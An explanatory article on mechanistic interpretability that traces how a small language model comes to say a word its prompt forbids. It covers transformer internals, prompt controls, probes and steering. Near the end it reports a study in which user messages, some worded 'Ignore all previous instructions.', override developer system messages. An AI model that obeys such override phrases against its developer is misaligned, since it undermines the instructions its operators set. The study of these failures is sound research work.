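# Tracing how a small language model goes from a stated rule to breaking it

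## How a rule in the prompt can reach the output

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. People direct these models mostly by writing instructions in the text, but the output does not always follow them. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, studies the computation inside a model as well as its outputs. If the model is transparent, meaning that researchers can read and change its weights and its intermediate values (activations), they can try to trace an instruction from the prompt to the output.

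A small model given the prompt "Answer with one word. Do not say Paris. The capital of France is" answers "Paris". The second sentence of the prompt is a rule, meaning an instruction that permits, requires or forbids something in the output. The answer is a violation, meaning only that it fails a test fixed in advance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of prompts of this type, counts a violation whenever the forbidden word appears in the answer as a whole word, regardless of capitalization, and uses no other criterion. The term therefore implies no intent. The test gives the same result whether the words "do not" had no effect on the model or almost enough to prevent the answer.

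A trace has to tell such cases apart. For this prompt, it would have to find where the words "Do not say Paris" affect the model's internal state, how that effect reaches the place where the model computes its answer, what else there favours "Paris", and why those other influences outweigh the rule. It should also explain why the same model complies when the rule forbids some other word.

### The parts of a transformer

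Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this architecture in full. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Paris prompt has about fifteen. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, with 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and several thousand in a model with 8 billion parameters.

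Each token's vector travels up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. That output stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it. The Paris prompt has one stream per token, and the one above "is" matters most because the model computes the next word from the top of that stream.

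Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Only the heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A head working at "is" computes a query vector from the stream there and compares it with a key vector from every token up to that point. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". Elhage's group pointed out that queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while the values and the last matrix separately determine what it copies. This distinction matters for a prohibition because a head that attends to "Paris" in the rule can copy either something like "forbidden: Paris" or just "Paris".

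The feed-forward layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. It cannot fetch information from the rule, only transform what the heads have already copied to that position.

Attention cannot carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. The model computes the stream above "not" without any information about "Paris", two places later, so the combination "not Paris" can form at "Paris" at the earliest. All the tokens of "The capital of France is" come after the rule and can draw on it. The rule can affect the answer only through at least one attention head, because only attention heads carry information from the second sentence to the stream above "is".

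After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest score, however small its lead.

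### The answer as a sum

Because every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector above "is" is a plain sum. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write it out for a model with L layers, where A stands for the attention output of a layer and F for its feed-forward output:

h_final = embedding + (A₁ + F₁) + (A₂ + F₂) + … + (A_L + F_L)

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 28-layer model that Rana studied, the sum has 57 terms, and each attention term splits further into one term per head. The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of the normalised final vector and the unembedding vector for "Paris". Dot products distribute over sums, so each component contributes its own share of the logit. But the normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually fix that number at its value from the actual run, and the shares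 then add up to the model's real logit.

Suppose only three components matter and the only possible answers are "Paris" and "Lyon". "Lyon" is false but breaks no rule. All the numbers here are invented.

| Component | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Lyon" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer that completes "capital of France" | +6.0 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Attention head that carries the prohibition | −3.0 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
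| Attention head that copies a word from the rule | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Logit | 4.5 | 4.3 | +0.2 |

The last column gives the logit difference, which is the score of one candidate answer minus that of the other. With the rule in the prompt, "Paris" leads by 0.2, which gives it a probability of 55 percent, usually called the constrained probability, P1. Without the rule, both heads have no information about it to carry, the difference is 2.5, and the probability is 92 percent, usually called the baseline probability, P0. The rule makes "Paris" much less likely, but greedy decoding still outputs it every time, which violates the rule.

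The arithmetic doesn't identify a single component as the cause. Without the copying head, the difference falls to −1.0 and "Lyon" scores higher. "Lyon" also scores higher without the feed-forward layer, at −2.3, and would have done so if the prohibition had been a tenth stronger. Identifying the cause is even harder in a real model, because removing a component changes the input of every later one. The sum also leaves out indirect effects. A head that brings "not" to the stream above "Paris" adds nothing to the stream above "is", so it has no row in such a table, even though the prohibition may depend on it.

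### Where a rule can fail

The model may fail to register the rule. The embedding of "not" is always present at its own position, but to register the rule the model must also connect "not" to "Paris". If it doesn't, the residual stream at "Paris" contains nothing that distinguishes a forbidden word from a requested one. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) should then do no better than chance at telling the two apart, there or at any later token, and changing "Do not say Paris" to "Do say Paris" should leave the logits about the same. This failure looks rare for simple negation. Zhou's team tested six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". Adding the negation moved the logit difference in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, although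 the correct answer to the negated prompt had the higher logit in only 45 to 58 percent. These prompts negate a description rather than forbid a word, so the figures may not carry over to prohibitions.

A model can also represent a rule at the rule's own tokens without that information reaching the position where the model produces its answer. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, show that information about an instruction does have to move between positions. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prompts that list two fields and ask for the value of one, and on two similar tasks. They used activation patching, replacing the activations at the word naming the requested field with those from a prompt naming the other field. In the early layers, this flipped the answer. Past a certain depth it hardly ever did, because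 the information had already moved to other positions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the residual stream at the last token had almost no effect before that depth and a growing effect after it, though never as large as at the instruction word.

None of these tasks contains a prohibition, but they suggest what to expect if a rule is lost before it reaches the output position. There would be a clear trace of the rule above "Paris" and none above "is", and P1 would be about equal to P0. Replacing the stream above "is" with the one from a run without the rule should then have almost no effect. The rule may move in more than one step, and each would need checking. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found that attention first moves "not" to the negated word, and that heads in the middle layers then move the combination to the output position.

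In the invented table, the rule reaches the output but is outweighed. P1 should be clearly lower than P0, and some components at the last position should push "Paris" down relative to a run without the rule, while others push it up by more. Switching off the components that push it up most should make the model comply. Zhou and colleagues explain the wrong answers in their data in roughly this way. In their account, attention in the later layers promotes words associated with the concept that the prompt negates ("frog" after "not an amphibian"), so the output doesn't reflect the negation even though the model processed it correctly. Such failures should occur where P0 is high, because the rule has the most to overcome there.

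Finally, the rule may make a violation more likely because it has to name the word it forbids. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which had one layer and no feed-forward parts, 10 of 12 heads were mainly copying heads. Such a head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to, and it attends mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next. After "The capital of France is", few tokens are more plausible than "Paris", and the rule has put that word in the prompt. If copying dominates, P1 should be higher than P0, some head should attend from "is" back to the rule and add to the logit of "Paris", and a rule that avoids the name ("do not name the city") should not have this effect. Models of 8 billion parameters are very different from one-layer models, but Rana measured P1 above P0 in 27 percent of the violations by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

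These failures can occur together, and one can hide another. The copying head in the table adds 1.2 to the lead of "Paris", but the rule overall lowers that lead by 2.3, so comparing P0 with P1 would not reveal the copying. An early failure can also cause a later one. If information from "not" doesn't reach "Paris", a head that would otherwise carry the prohibition may carry only the word itself.

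### Presence, cause and algorithm

Someone tracing a rule through a model can easily confuse three questions: whether the information "Paris is forbidden" is present at some point in the model, whether it affected the answer, and what procedure the model ran on it. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a request, to explain the difference between information being present in a model and that information causing its behaviour. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. Some earlier computation may drive both the activations and the refusal, with the layer itself playing no part. Researchers catalogued many such decodable properties between 2016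 and 2019, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care over what to infer from the presence of information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that does establish an effect, but only for the prompts and the change tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal.

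*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws finer distinctions with the formula "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". On the Paris prompt, a head may contribute heavily to the logit of "Paris" because it favours place names in general. Replacing the stream above "is" may change the answer because any large disturbance there would. The paper proposes a control matched to the particular variable. Here, one could repeat the replacement with activations from a prompt that forbids "Rome". If the answer changes just as much, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to changes at that position but provides no evidence about the ban on "Paris".

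Knowing what causes an output does not settle which algorithm the model uses. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model may handle "not Y". It may promote everything that fits the subject and then suppress Y, or it may construct a representation of "not Y" that promotes the alternatives directly. In the table, the head that carries the prohibition lowers the logit of "Paris" by 3.0 and raises that of "Lyon" by 0.5, which is mostly suppression. A head that left "Paris" alone and added 3.5 to "Lyon" would get the same result in any experiment scored on the logit difference, so telling the two apart requires examining what the head writes. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B use both processes at once, but construction is more prominent.

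Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a substitute for a model out of more readable parts and correct its errors on one chosen prompt, so that it reproduces the original's logits exactly. They warn that the two may use different mechanisms despite this match, and they test for this by perturbing both and comparing the responses. Their diagrams also show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. For the Paris prompt, such a diagram could show "Paris" moving from the rule to the last position, but not why a head attended to the rule.

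## Choosing the model, the rule and the comparison prompts

Tracing a violation means comparing runs of one model on prompts that differ in a known way. Many of the problems that can spoil this comparison arise during setup, before anyone looks at activations. The model may be unable to follow the rule, the test for violations may give wrong results, or the prompts may differ in more than the rule.

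### What different models offer

The first requirement is a model whose weights anyone can download, since a company's online interface usually returns only text. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) all meet this requirement, but they differ in what else is available for them.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can study how the model came to break a rule as well as how it does so. For instance, they could count how often the training text contains a prohibition followed by the word it forbids. Researchers have long relied on Pythia, a 2023 suite of models that share one training recipe and come with checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) calls Pythia one of the most widely used suites of its kind and announces a new suite from Ai2, Olmicro. It was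 released on November 30, 2026, and consists of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, Olmicro has 1,707 checkpoints and its training data is public.

Olmicro is nevertheless awkward for tracing a prohibition. Its models are base models, trained to continue text but not to treat "Do not say Paris" as a command. They also have four recurrent layers for every attention layer. A recurrent layer passes a running summary from each token to the next, so the rule can affect the answer through these layers as well as through the attention heads, and a trace would have to follow both routes. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 (2026) released in March, also mixes the two kinds of layer. Olmo 3 is a better fit because it includes an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. According to Interconnects'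 *Olmo 3*, it comes with its full training data, code, checkpoints and training logs.

Other researchers choose a model because tools for studying it already exist. A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Ideally, each direction, or feature, responds to one recognisable property of the text. A transcoder similarly uses a few active features to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Training either tool for every layer takes a lot of compute, so it helps if someone has already done it.

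Gemma 3 has the broadest coverage. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the two smallest models, it adds cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to all later feed-forward layers. Each set has one version for the base model and another for the instruction-tuned model. The team made the second version by training further on the model's own replies to users. This matters for studying rules because a dictionary trained only on ordinary text may lack features for commands. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, but only one of them, with 27 billion parameters, is instruction-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries, but no transcoders, for instruction-tuned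 Qwen3 models.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that turns such parts into a diagram of one prompt. It includes transcoders for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion). It can explain a single logit or the difference between two, such as "Paris" minus "Lyon". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for the Gemma model and up to 40 for larger ones.

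None of these families is the newest. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but even its smallest model has 5.1 billion parameters in total, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026). Tools of this kind may also take a while to reach new models, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given basic research on such tools a lower priority.

A model without transcoders is still usable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with the models' own neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward layer. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a small linear correction for the output. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, layers reduced this way preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. In late layers, more than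 half of the transcoders' activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The transcoders did better on very specific features. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A rule about one word may well depend on features that specific.

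Weight-sparse models, which training leaves with few connections to follow, are easier to read than any of these but less capable.

### When the model is too small

Small models take less compute to trace and have fewer parts to search, but they are also less likely to follow rules at all. If a model cannot connect "not" with the word after "say" in any prompt, it answers "Paris" as if the rule weren't there. A trace would correctly show no sign of the prohibition, but because the model can't process the rule, the trace wouldn't help explain how a rule that a model does process can be overridden.

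Prompts that give the forbidden word one equally good alternative, such as "Heads or tails? Do not say heads," test whether a model can follow prohibitions better than the overall violation rate does. Without the rule, each answer should have a probability near 50 percent. With the rule, a model that can follow prohibitions should give "heads" a probability near zero, while one that cannot will leave it unchanged or raise it. The researcher should use many pairs of answers and forbid each member in turn, so that a general preference for "heads" cancels out. The overall violation rate can mislead because a model that rarely uses a word will appear to obey a ban on it, and a capable model may fail on every prompt where the forbidden answer is nearly certain.

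If a model passes this test but still answers "Paris" to the question about France, it has the ability, and something about that prompt kept the ability from determining the answer. It makes sense to move to a larger model in the same family if the model fails the test. This is easy with Gemma 3 because the same kinds of dictionary are available for five model sizes.

### A rule with a clear violation

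The forbidden answer should be a single token in the chosen model's vocabulary, so that the decision happens at one position and a researcher can read P0 and P1 exactly from the softmax. If the tokenizer splits a name in two, the first piece may also begin a permitted word, so the violation becomes final only one step later. Even a name like "Paris" usually has separate tokens for the forms with and without a preceding space. A test that treats such variants as the same answer has to add up their probabilities.

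Code should decide what counts as a violation, and a person should then check the code. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule, with a program to check each kind. The models are far larger than those in most traces (the smallest Llama has 70 billion parameters), but the measurement problems are the same. An audit of an earlier version with 30 kinds of rule found errors in 10.2 percent of the reported failures. The most common error involved models that kept a rule in the text and then broke it in an added note about the rule. For example, a model might avoid the letter "j" throughout and then add "I avoided the letter 'j'". The reply "I can't say Paris" would fail a whole-word test in the same way. The researcher may still count it as a violation, but it needs its own category because it has a different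 cause from the plain answer "Paris".

The model should also break the rule on some prompts and keep it on others, so that the trace can compare the two outcomes. Vasileva tried each kind of rule on three models and adjusted the rules, aiming for a success rate between 20 and 80 percent. For a forbidden word, P0 is the natural thing to adjust. Questions whose usual answers range from fairly likely to almost certain, as in Rana's 2,500 prompts, should produce both outcomes.

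One rule per prompt is enough. Across Vasileva's 15 models, the average success rate on each rule, when a prompt contained k rules, closely followed this formula:

success rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

When given eight rules, models followed each one about 41 percent of the time but all eight in only 5.7 percent of responses. Failures of different rules were mostly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067. The exceptions were rules that depend on the same property of the output. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. If a prompt has several rules, a researcher might therefore trace a violation that is only a by-product of another.

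Rules forbidding certain words were among those least affected by the presence of other rules. Models obeyed them 90 percent of the time overall and 87 percent of the time when the prompt contained at least eight rules. These figures are a poor guide to the Paris prompt, because a short essay can avoid almost any given word, whereas "The capital of France is" has only one true completion.

### When the rule conflicts with the task

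Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory rules to see which rules models would break. When a prompt banned a letter and required words that contain it, models included the words 73 to 100 percent of the time and observed the ban at most 7 percent of the time. When a prompt banned digits and required numbers written as digits, models observed the ban 84 to 91 percent of the time and met the requirement at most 4 percent of the time. So models don't consistently favor either prohibitions or requirements.

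A rule's difficulty did not consistently predict whether models kept it, either. When given many rules that could not all be satisfied, models mostly broke those that require continuous counting, such as an exact number of characters, and kept bans on words. But when two rules directly contradicted each other, models sometimes kept the more demanding one. In one pair, the first rule required each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one, and the second banned repeating any word. Models kept the first rule 62 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. Vasileva suggests that models preserve the rule that has taken more planning, but this comparison used only three prompts.

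The Paris prompt contains a conflict of the same type, because the correct answer is the one word the rule forbids. The model might therefore answer "Paris" because truth takes priority over the rule. The prompt "A large city in France is" removes that conflict, since "Lyon" is true and permitted. If the model still answers "Paris" about as often with this prompt, the conflict is unlikely to be the main cause.

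### Why a ban on a letter is harder to interpret

A forbidden letter is as easy to detect as a forbidden word, but its violations are harder to interpret. Vasileva found 4,022 responses in which a model tried to avoid a letter and failed. The first forbidden letter appeared within the first fifth of the response in 70.6 percent of them, and its median position was 7.8 percent of the way through. Vasileva concludes that models fail at the outset rather than gradually losing control as the response goes on.

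A model that ignored the ban might produce much the same figure. The study banned moderately common letters, and a letter that makes up 4 percent of English text has an even chance of appearing within the first 17 letters of a passage. That is the first 7 percent of a 50-word answer, which has roughly 250 letters. Medians for individual models ranged from 1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. The late violations suggest that the models followed the ban for a while, but interpreting the early ones requires knowing where the same letter first appears when it isn't banned.

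### Five versions of one prompt

When the rule forbids a word, five prompts can supply this and the other missing comparisons. Each begins with "Answer with one word." and ends with "The capital of France is", and only the sentence between them changes.

| Version | Middle sentence | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | (none) | The question alone accounts for the answer |
| Permission | You may say Paris. | Seeing the word "Paris" changes the answer |
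| Rule | Do not say Paris. | |
| Other word | Do not say Rome. | Any prohibition changes the answer |
| Filler | It is now noon. | Any additional sentence changes the answer |

The version without a rule gives P0, and the version with the rule gives P1. The rule adds the prohibition, the name of the city and five more tokens of text, and the difference between P0 and P1 combines their effects. The other three versions help to separate these effects. All the probabilities of "Paris" in the following table are invented.

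| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 90% |
| Filler | 60% | 89% |
| Permission | 95% | 93% |
| Other word | 62% | 52% |
| Rule | 70% | 50% |

The permission row suggests that the prohibition has a strong effect on Model A, since changing "You may" to "Do not" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 95 to 70 percent. That is still above the 60 percent measured without the rule, because mentioning the word raises the probability by more than the prohibition lowers it. With only the first and last rows, the prohibition would appear to have no effect.

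The effects are easier to compare as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the logit difference when there are only two possible answers. The permission sentence adds 2.54 relative to the filler, and changing permission to prohibition subtracts 2.10, so the net effect of the prohibition is +0.44. Splitting the effect this way assumes that naming the city has the same effect in both sentences, which may not be true. Permission may also encourage the answer itself. A sentence such as "My aunt likes Paris.", which mentions the city without permitting anything, would show how much of the increase comes from the name.

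Model B presents the opposite danger, that the rule against "Paris" will seem to have a larger effect than it does. The rule lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90 to 50 percent, but a ban on "Rome" lowers it almost as far, to 52 percent. Perhaps any prohibition makes this model more likely to begin with a refusal or an explanation. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would look for components specific to the ban on "Paris" and would find components that respond to prohibitions in general.

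The filler matters for a similar reason, as one of Vasileva's experiments illustrates. Vasileva tested whether models could satisfy more rules if they planned first, and compared the planning prompt with a control that had the same token budget but no request to plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell below 50 percent at three simultaneous rules in the original runs and at five in the control. Without the control, this gain from the larger token budget alone would have looked like a benefit of planning.

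The same five versions are worth building for a question about Italy, with "Rome" as the target and "Paris" as the other word. Each prohibition then serves once as the rule and once as the control, so peculiarities of either name affect both conditions equally.

### Keeping the tokens aligned

Activation patching makes sense only if the token positions in the two runs correspond. If the tokenizer keeps every word and full stop whole, "Paris" is the ninth token of the prompt with the rule. Deleting "not" would make it the eighth, and a patch at position nine would put the full stop's activation where the activation for "Paris" belongs. Changing the rule to "You may say Paris." avoids this because it has the same number of tokens as "Do not say Paris." and keeps "Paris" in the same position.

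The version without a rule is five tokens shorter, so it cannot match in this way. It works for measuring P0, but patching needs the filler version instead. A replacement for the forbidden word must also have the same number of tokens, which rules out many longer city names. The only reliable check is to run every prompt, including the chat format's markers, through the model's own tokenizer. All versions should also put the rule in the same part of the conversation, since a model may treat developer and user instructions differently.

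### Samples, prompts and uncertainty

Greedy decoding doesn't show how close a decision was. For a single-token answer, the softmax gives the exact probability, so sampling is unnecessary. For longer answers, where the word may appear at any point, the researcher has to sample many responses and count the violations.

Twenty responses to one prompt are not independent evidence. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every rule. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate should have risen by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, but it rose by at most 22 to 24. The five responses almost always differed in wording but tended to repeat the same failure.

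A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. With N responses in total, m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between outcomes on the same prompt, the effective number of independent observations is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 prompts with 20 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 190 independent observations, not 2,000. Getting many more would require more prompts, because more responses per prompt would barely help.

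Error bars should reflect this. In a bootstrap by prompt, the researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each prompt drawn. They recompute the violation rate, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. Drawing individual responses instead would make the range far too narrow. Each draw should keep the five versions of a prompt together, because the experiment measures the differences between them. If many prompts share a forbidden word, it is safer to draw forbidden words at random and keep all the prompts for each one.

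### Counting the successes as well

Suppose a model breaks the rule on 100 of 400 prompts, and one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the forbidden word in 80 of those violations and in 210 of the 300 compliant answers. The model then breaks the rule on 80 of the 290 prompts with strong attention, or 28 percent. The rate over all prompts is 25 percent, so the attention pattern barely helps to predict a violation, even though it appears in 80 percent of them.

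Rare violations make the problem worse. If a model breaks the rule on 20 of 1,000 prompts, a sign that occurs in 90 percent of violations and 10 percent of compliant answers will appear in 18 violations and 98 compliant answers. About 84 percent of the prompts that show the sign then end in compliance. Similarly, Rana's finding that P1 was above P0 in 27 percent of violations can help explain those violations only if the share is lower among compliant answers.

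A real difference between violations and compliant answers may simply reflect a difference in P0. Violations tend to occur where P0 is high, and a component that just favours the correct answer will be more active on those prompts. Comparing violations with compliant answers that have a similar P0 addresses this problem. This is another reason to choose questions so that both outcomes occur across a wide range of baseline probabilities.

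## Testing whether the model registers the rule

When the rule barely changes the answer, the five versions of the Paris prompt can't show whether the model failed to register the rule or registered it and answered "Paris" anyway. A probe can help tell these cases apart, but it is easy to train one that scores well for the wrong reason.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher runs the model on many prompts and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each prompt. Each vector gets a label y, which is 1 if some property holds for that prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

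p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise a loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, uses the standard form:

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N training prompts and grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights. With 4,096 weights, a probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,000 training prompts, whatever their labels, so only its accuracy on prompts outside the training set is informative. Repeating the procedure at other layers and positions shows where the property becomes readable.

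What a probe tests depends on the label it is trained to predict. If the label is whether the prompt forbids "Paris", a probe that can predict it from the activations at the final "is" shows that information about the rule has reached that position. A probe trained to predict whether the model will answer "Paris" might instead rely on anything that makes a violation likely, such as a high P0, even if the model never registered the rule. Most published probes of rule-following predict the model's output.

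If the label is whether the prompt forbids "Paris", and only the prompts that forbid it contain "not", the probe can succeed by detecting "not". One way to prevent this is to compare "Do not say Paris. You may say Rome." with "Do not say Rome. You may say Paris." Both contain the same words, so the probe needs some sign of which city the "not" applies to. Half of the prompts should put the permission first, or the probe could rely on which city comes earlier.

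### Checks on a probe's accuracy

Templates produce groups of related prompts, and a random split puts prompts from each group in both the training set and the test set. The probe can then classify a test prompt by its group's usual label. Holding out whole scenarios prevents this. For the Paris prompts, all versions of the question about France would go into either the training set or the test set.

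The conclusion can change depending on how much is held out of the probe's training data. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on older open models to predict whether a response would follow its instruction. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes reached 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on types missing from the training set, including forbidden keywords. A probe trained on format rules therefore may not work on a ban.

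A probe may also pick up a simple feature of the prompt that predicts the label. Training a second classifier on such features alone shows how much better the probe predicts the label than they do. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's program would pass its tests, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. The margin was much smaller in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), where adding the hidden state to prompt features improved the prediction of correctness by about three percentage points or less.

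Researchers also retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its held-out accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays higher, something is wrong with the split or the scoring. But shuffling labels one by one also breaks any link between a scenario and its usual outcome, so a probe that had only learned to recognise scenarios would pass too. If researchers instead shuffle labels by scenario, so that all prompts from one scenario share a label, such a probe would still score above chance when the same scenarios appear in both the training and test sets.

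### Conflicts between a developer and a user

Chat models usually receive a system message, written by the developer, before the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the two messages contain incompatible instructions. It uses 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as JSON against plain English, each with its own checking program. In one pair, one instruction requires the words "however" and "therefore", and the other bans them. The checker for this pair ignores the words when they are quoted.

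Eight instruction-tuned models received each pair under four conditions.

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One instruction | Task |
| B | (none) | One instruction, task |
| C | One instruction | Opposing instruction, task |
| D | (none) | Both instructions, task |

Each instruction in a pair took each role in turn. Condition C also combined five ways of wording the system message with five ways of wording the user's, from a bare instruction to "Ignore all previous instructions." With 50 tasks, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

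Every model followed at least 94 percent of the instructions in conditions A and B, so the failures in condition C were not due to difficult instructions. In condition C, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent across models. Condition D shows whether putting an instruction in the system message makes a model more likely to follow it. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it was the first of two in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest share in condition C, followed the instruction 29 points less often when it was in the system message.

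Balp-Straffon and colleagues then fitted three kinds of linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any output. They trained the probes to predict whether the response would follow the system message or the user, using equal numbers of each kind of response. The first probe scores a prompt along the line between the two groups' average activations, and its best accuracy was 0.81. The second corrects that line for how activations vary within each group, and its best was 0.97. The third, a logistic probe, reached 0.92. With shuffled labels, accuracy dropped to between 0.494 and 0.498.

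A better comparison for the 0.97 is a classifier given only which pair of instructions conflicted, how the two messages were worded and where each instruction appeared. It reached 0.80, because Llama nearly always follows the user's instruction on some pairs and does so less often on others. The activations therefore add 17 points.

Even this baseline may be too weak, because it adds one fixed amount for each fact and can't combine them. Suppose a model always answers in Spanish when one message asks for Spanish and the other for English. It then follows the system message when that message asks for Spanish, and the user when the user does. Predicting this requires combining the language pair with which message asks for which language. A table of past outcomes for every such combination might score well above 0.80 without using any activations. The researchers also split the data by outcome,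 not by pair, so the probe had seen all the pairs in training.

Results on two other models support this caution. Probes reached peak accuracies of 0.951 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 for gpt-oss-20b, again well above the surface classifier. But when the team trained a probe on one category of instruction and tested it on another, average accuracy fell to 0.50 and 0.56. Both peaks also came from tokens the models had already generated. Qwen's came from the last token, where the activations can reflect the finished answer. Llama's result is more useful for tracing because its probe worked before the answer began.

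So Llama can fail to follow the system message even though its activations contain information about the conflict. Before it writes the first word, they already contain a good deal of information about which instruction it will follow. It is less clear how far that information is a general signal about authority rather than many separate facts about JSON, tense and bullet points.

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for a general signal of compliance and didn't find one. They probed Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on nine kinds of rule, including "Generate a sentence without the word house". In Llama, probes for word bans averaged 82 percent accuracy across layers and positions, a single probe for all nine kinds averaged 72 percent, and probes for one kind of rule mostly transferred poorly to others.

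Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that probe accuracy stayed near chance until the response began, and concluded that models monitor rules as they write instead of planning ahead. Different setups may explain the seemingly conflicting Llama result above. Some of Rocchetti and Ferrara's responses came from existing datasets, so the model didn't choose the text, and its activations before the response can't predict whether that text will keep the rule. Once the response is under way, a probe for a word ban may only detect that the banned word, such as "house", has appeared.

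### Steering along a probe's direction

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along it changes the probe's output, and a natural next step is to check whether this changes the model's behaviour as well. In steering, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

while the model generates, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the size of the push.

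Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with four pairs of instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They ran each pair in both arrangements, with 96 responses for each. Without steering, the model followed the system message in 13.2 percent of responses.

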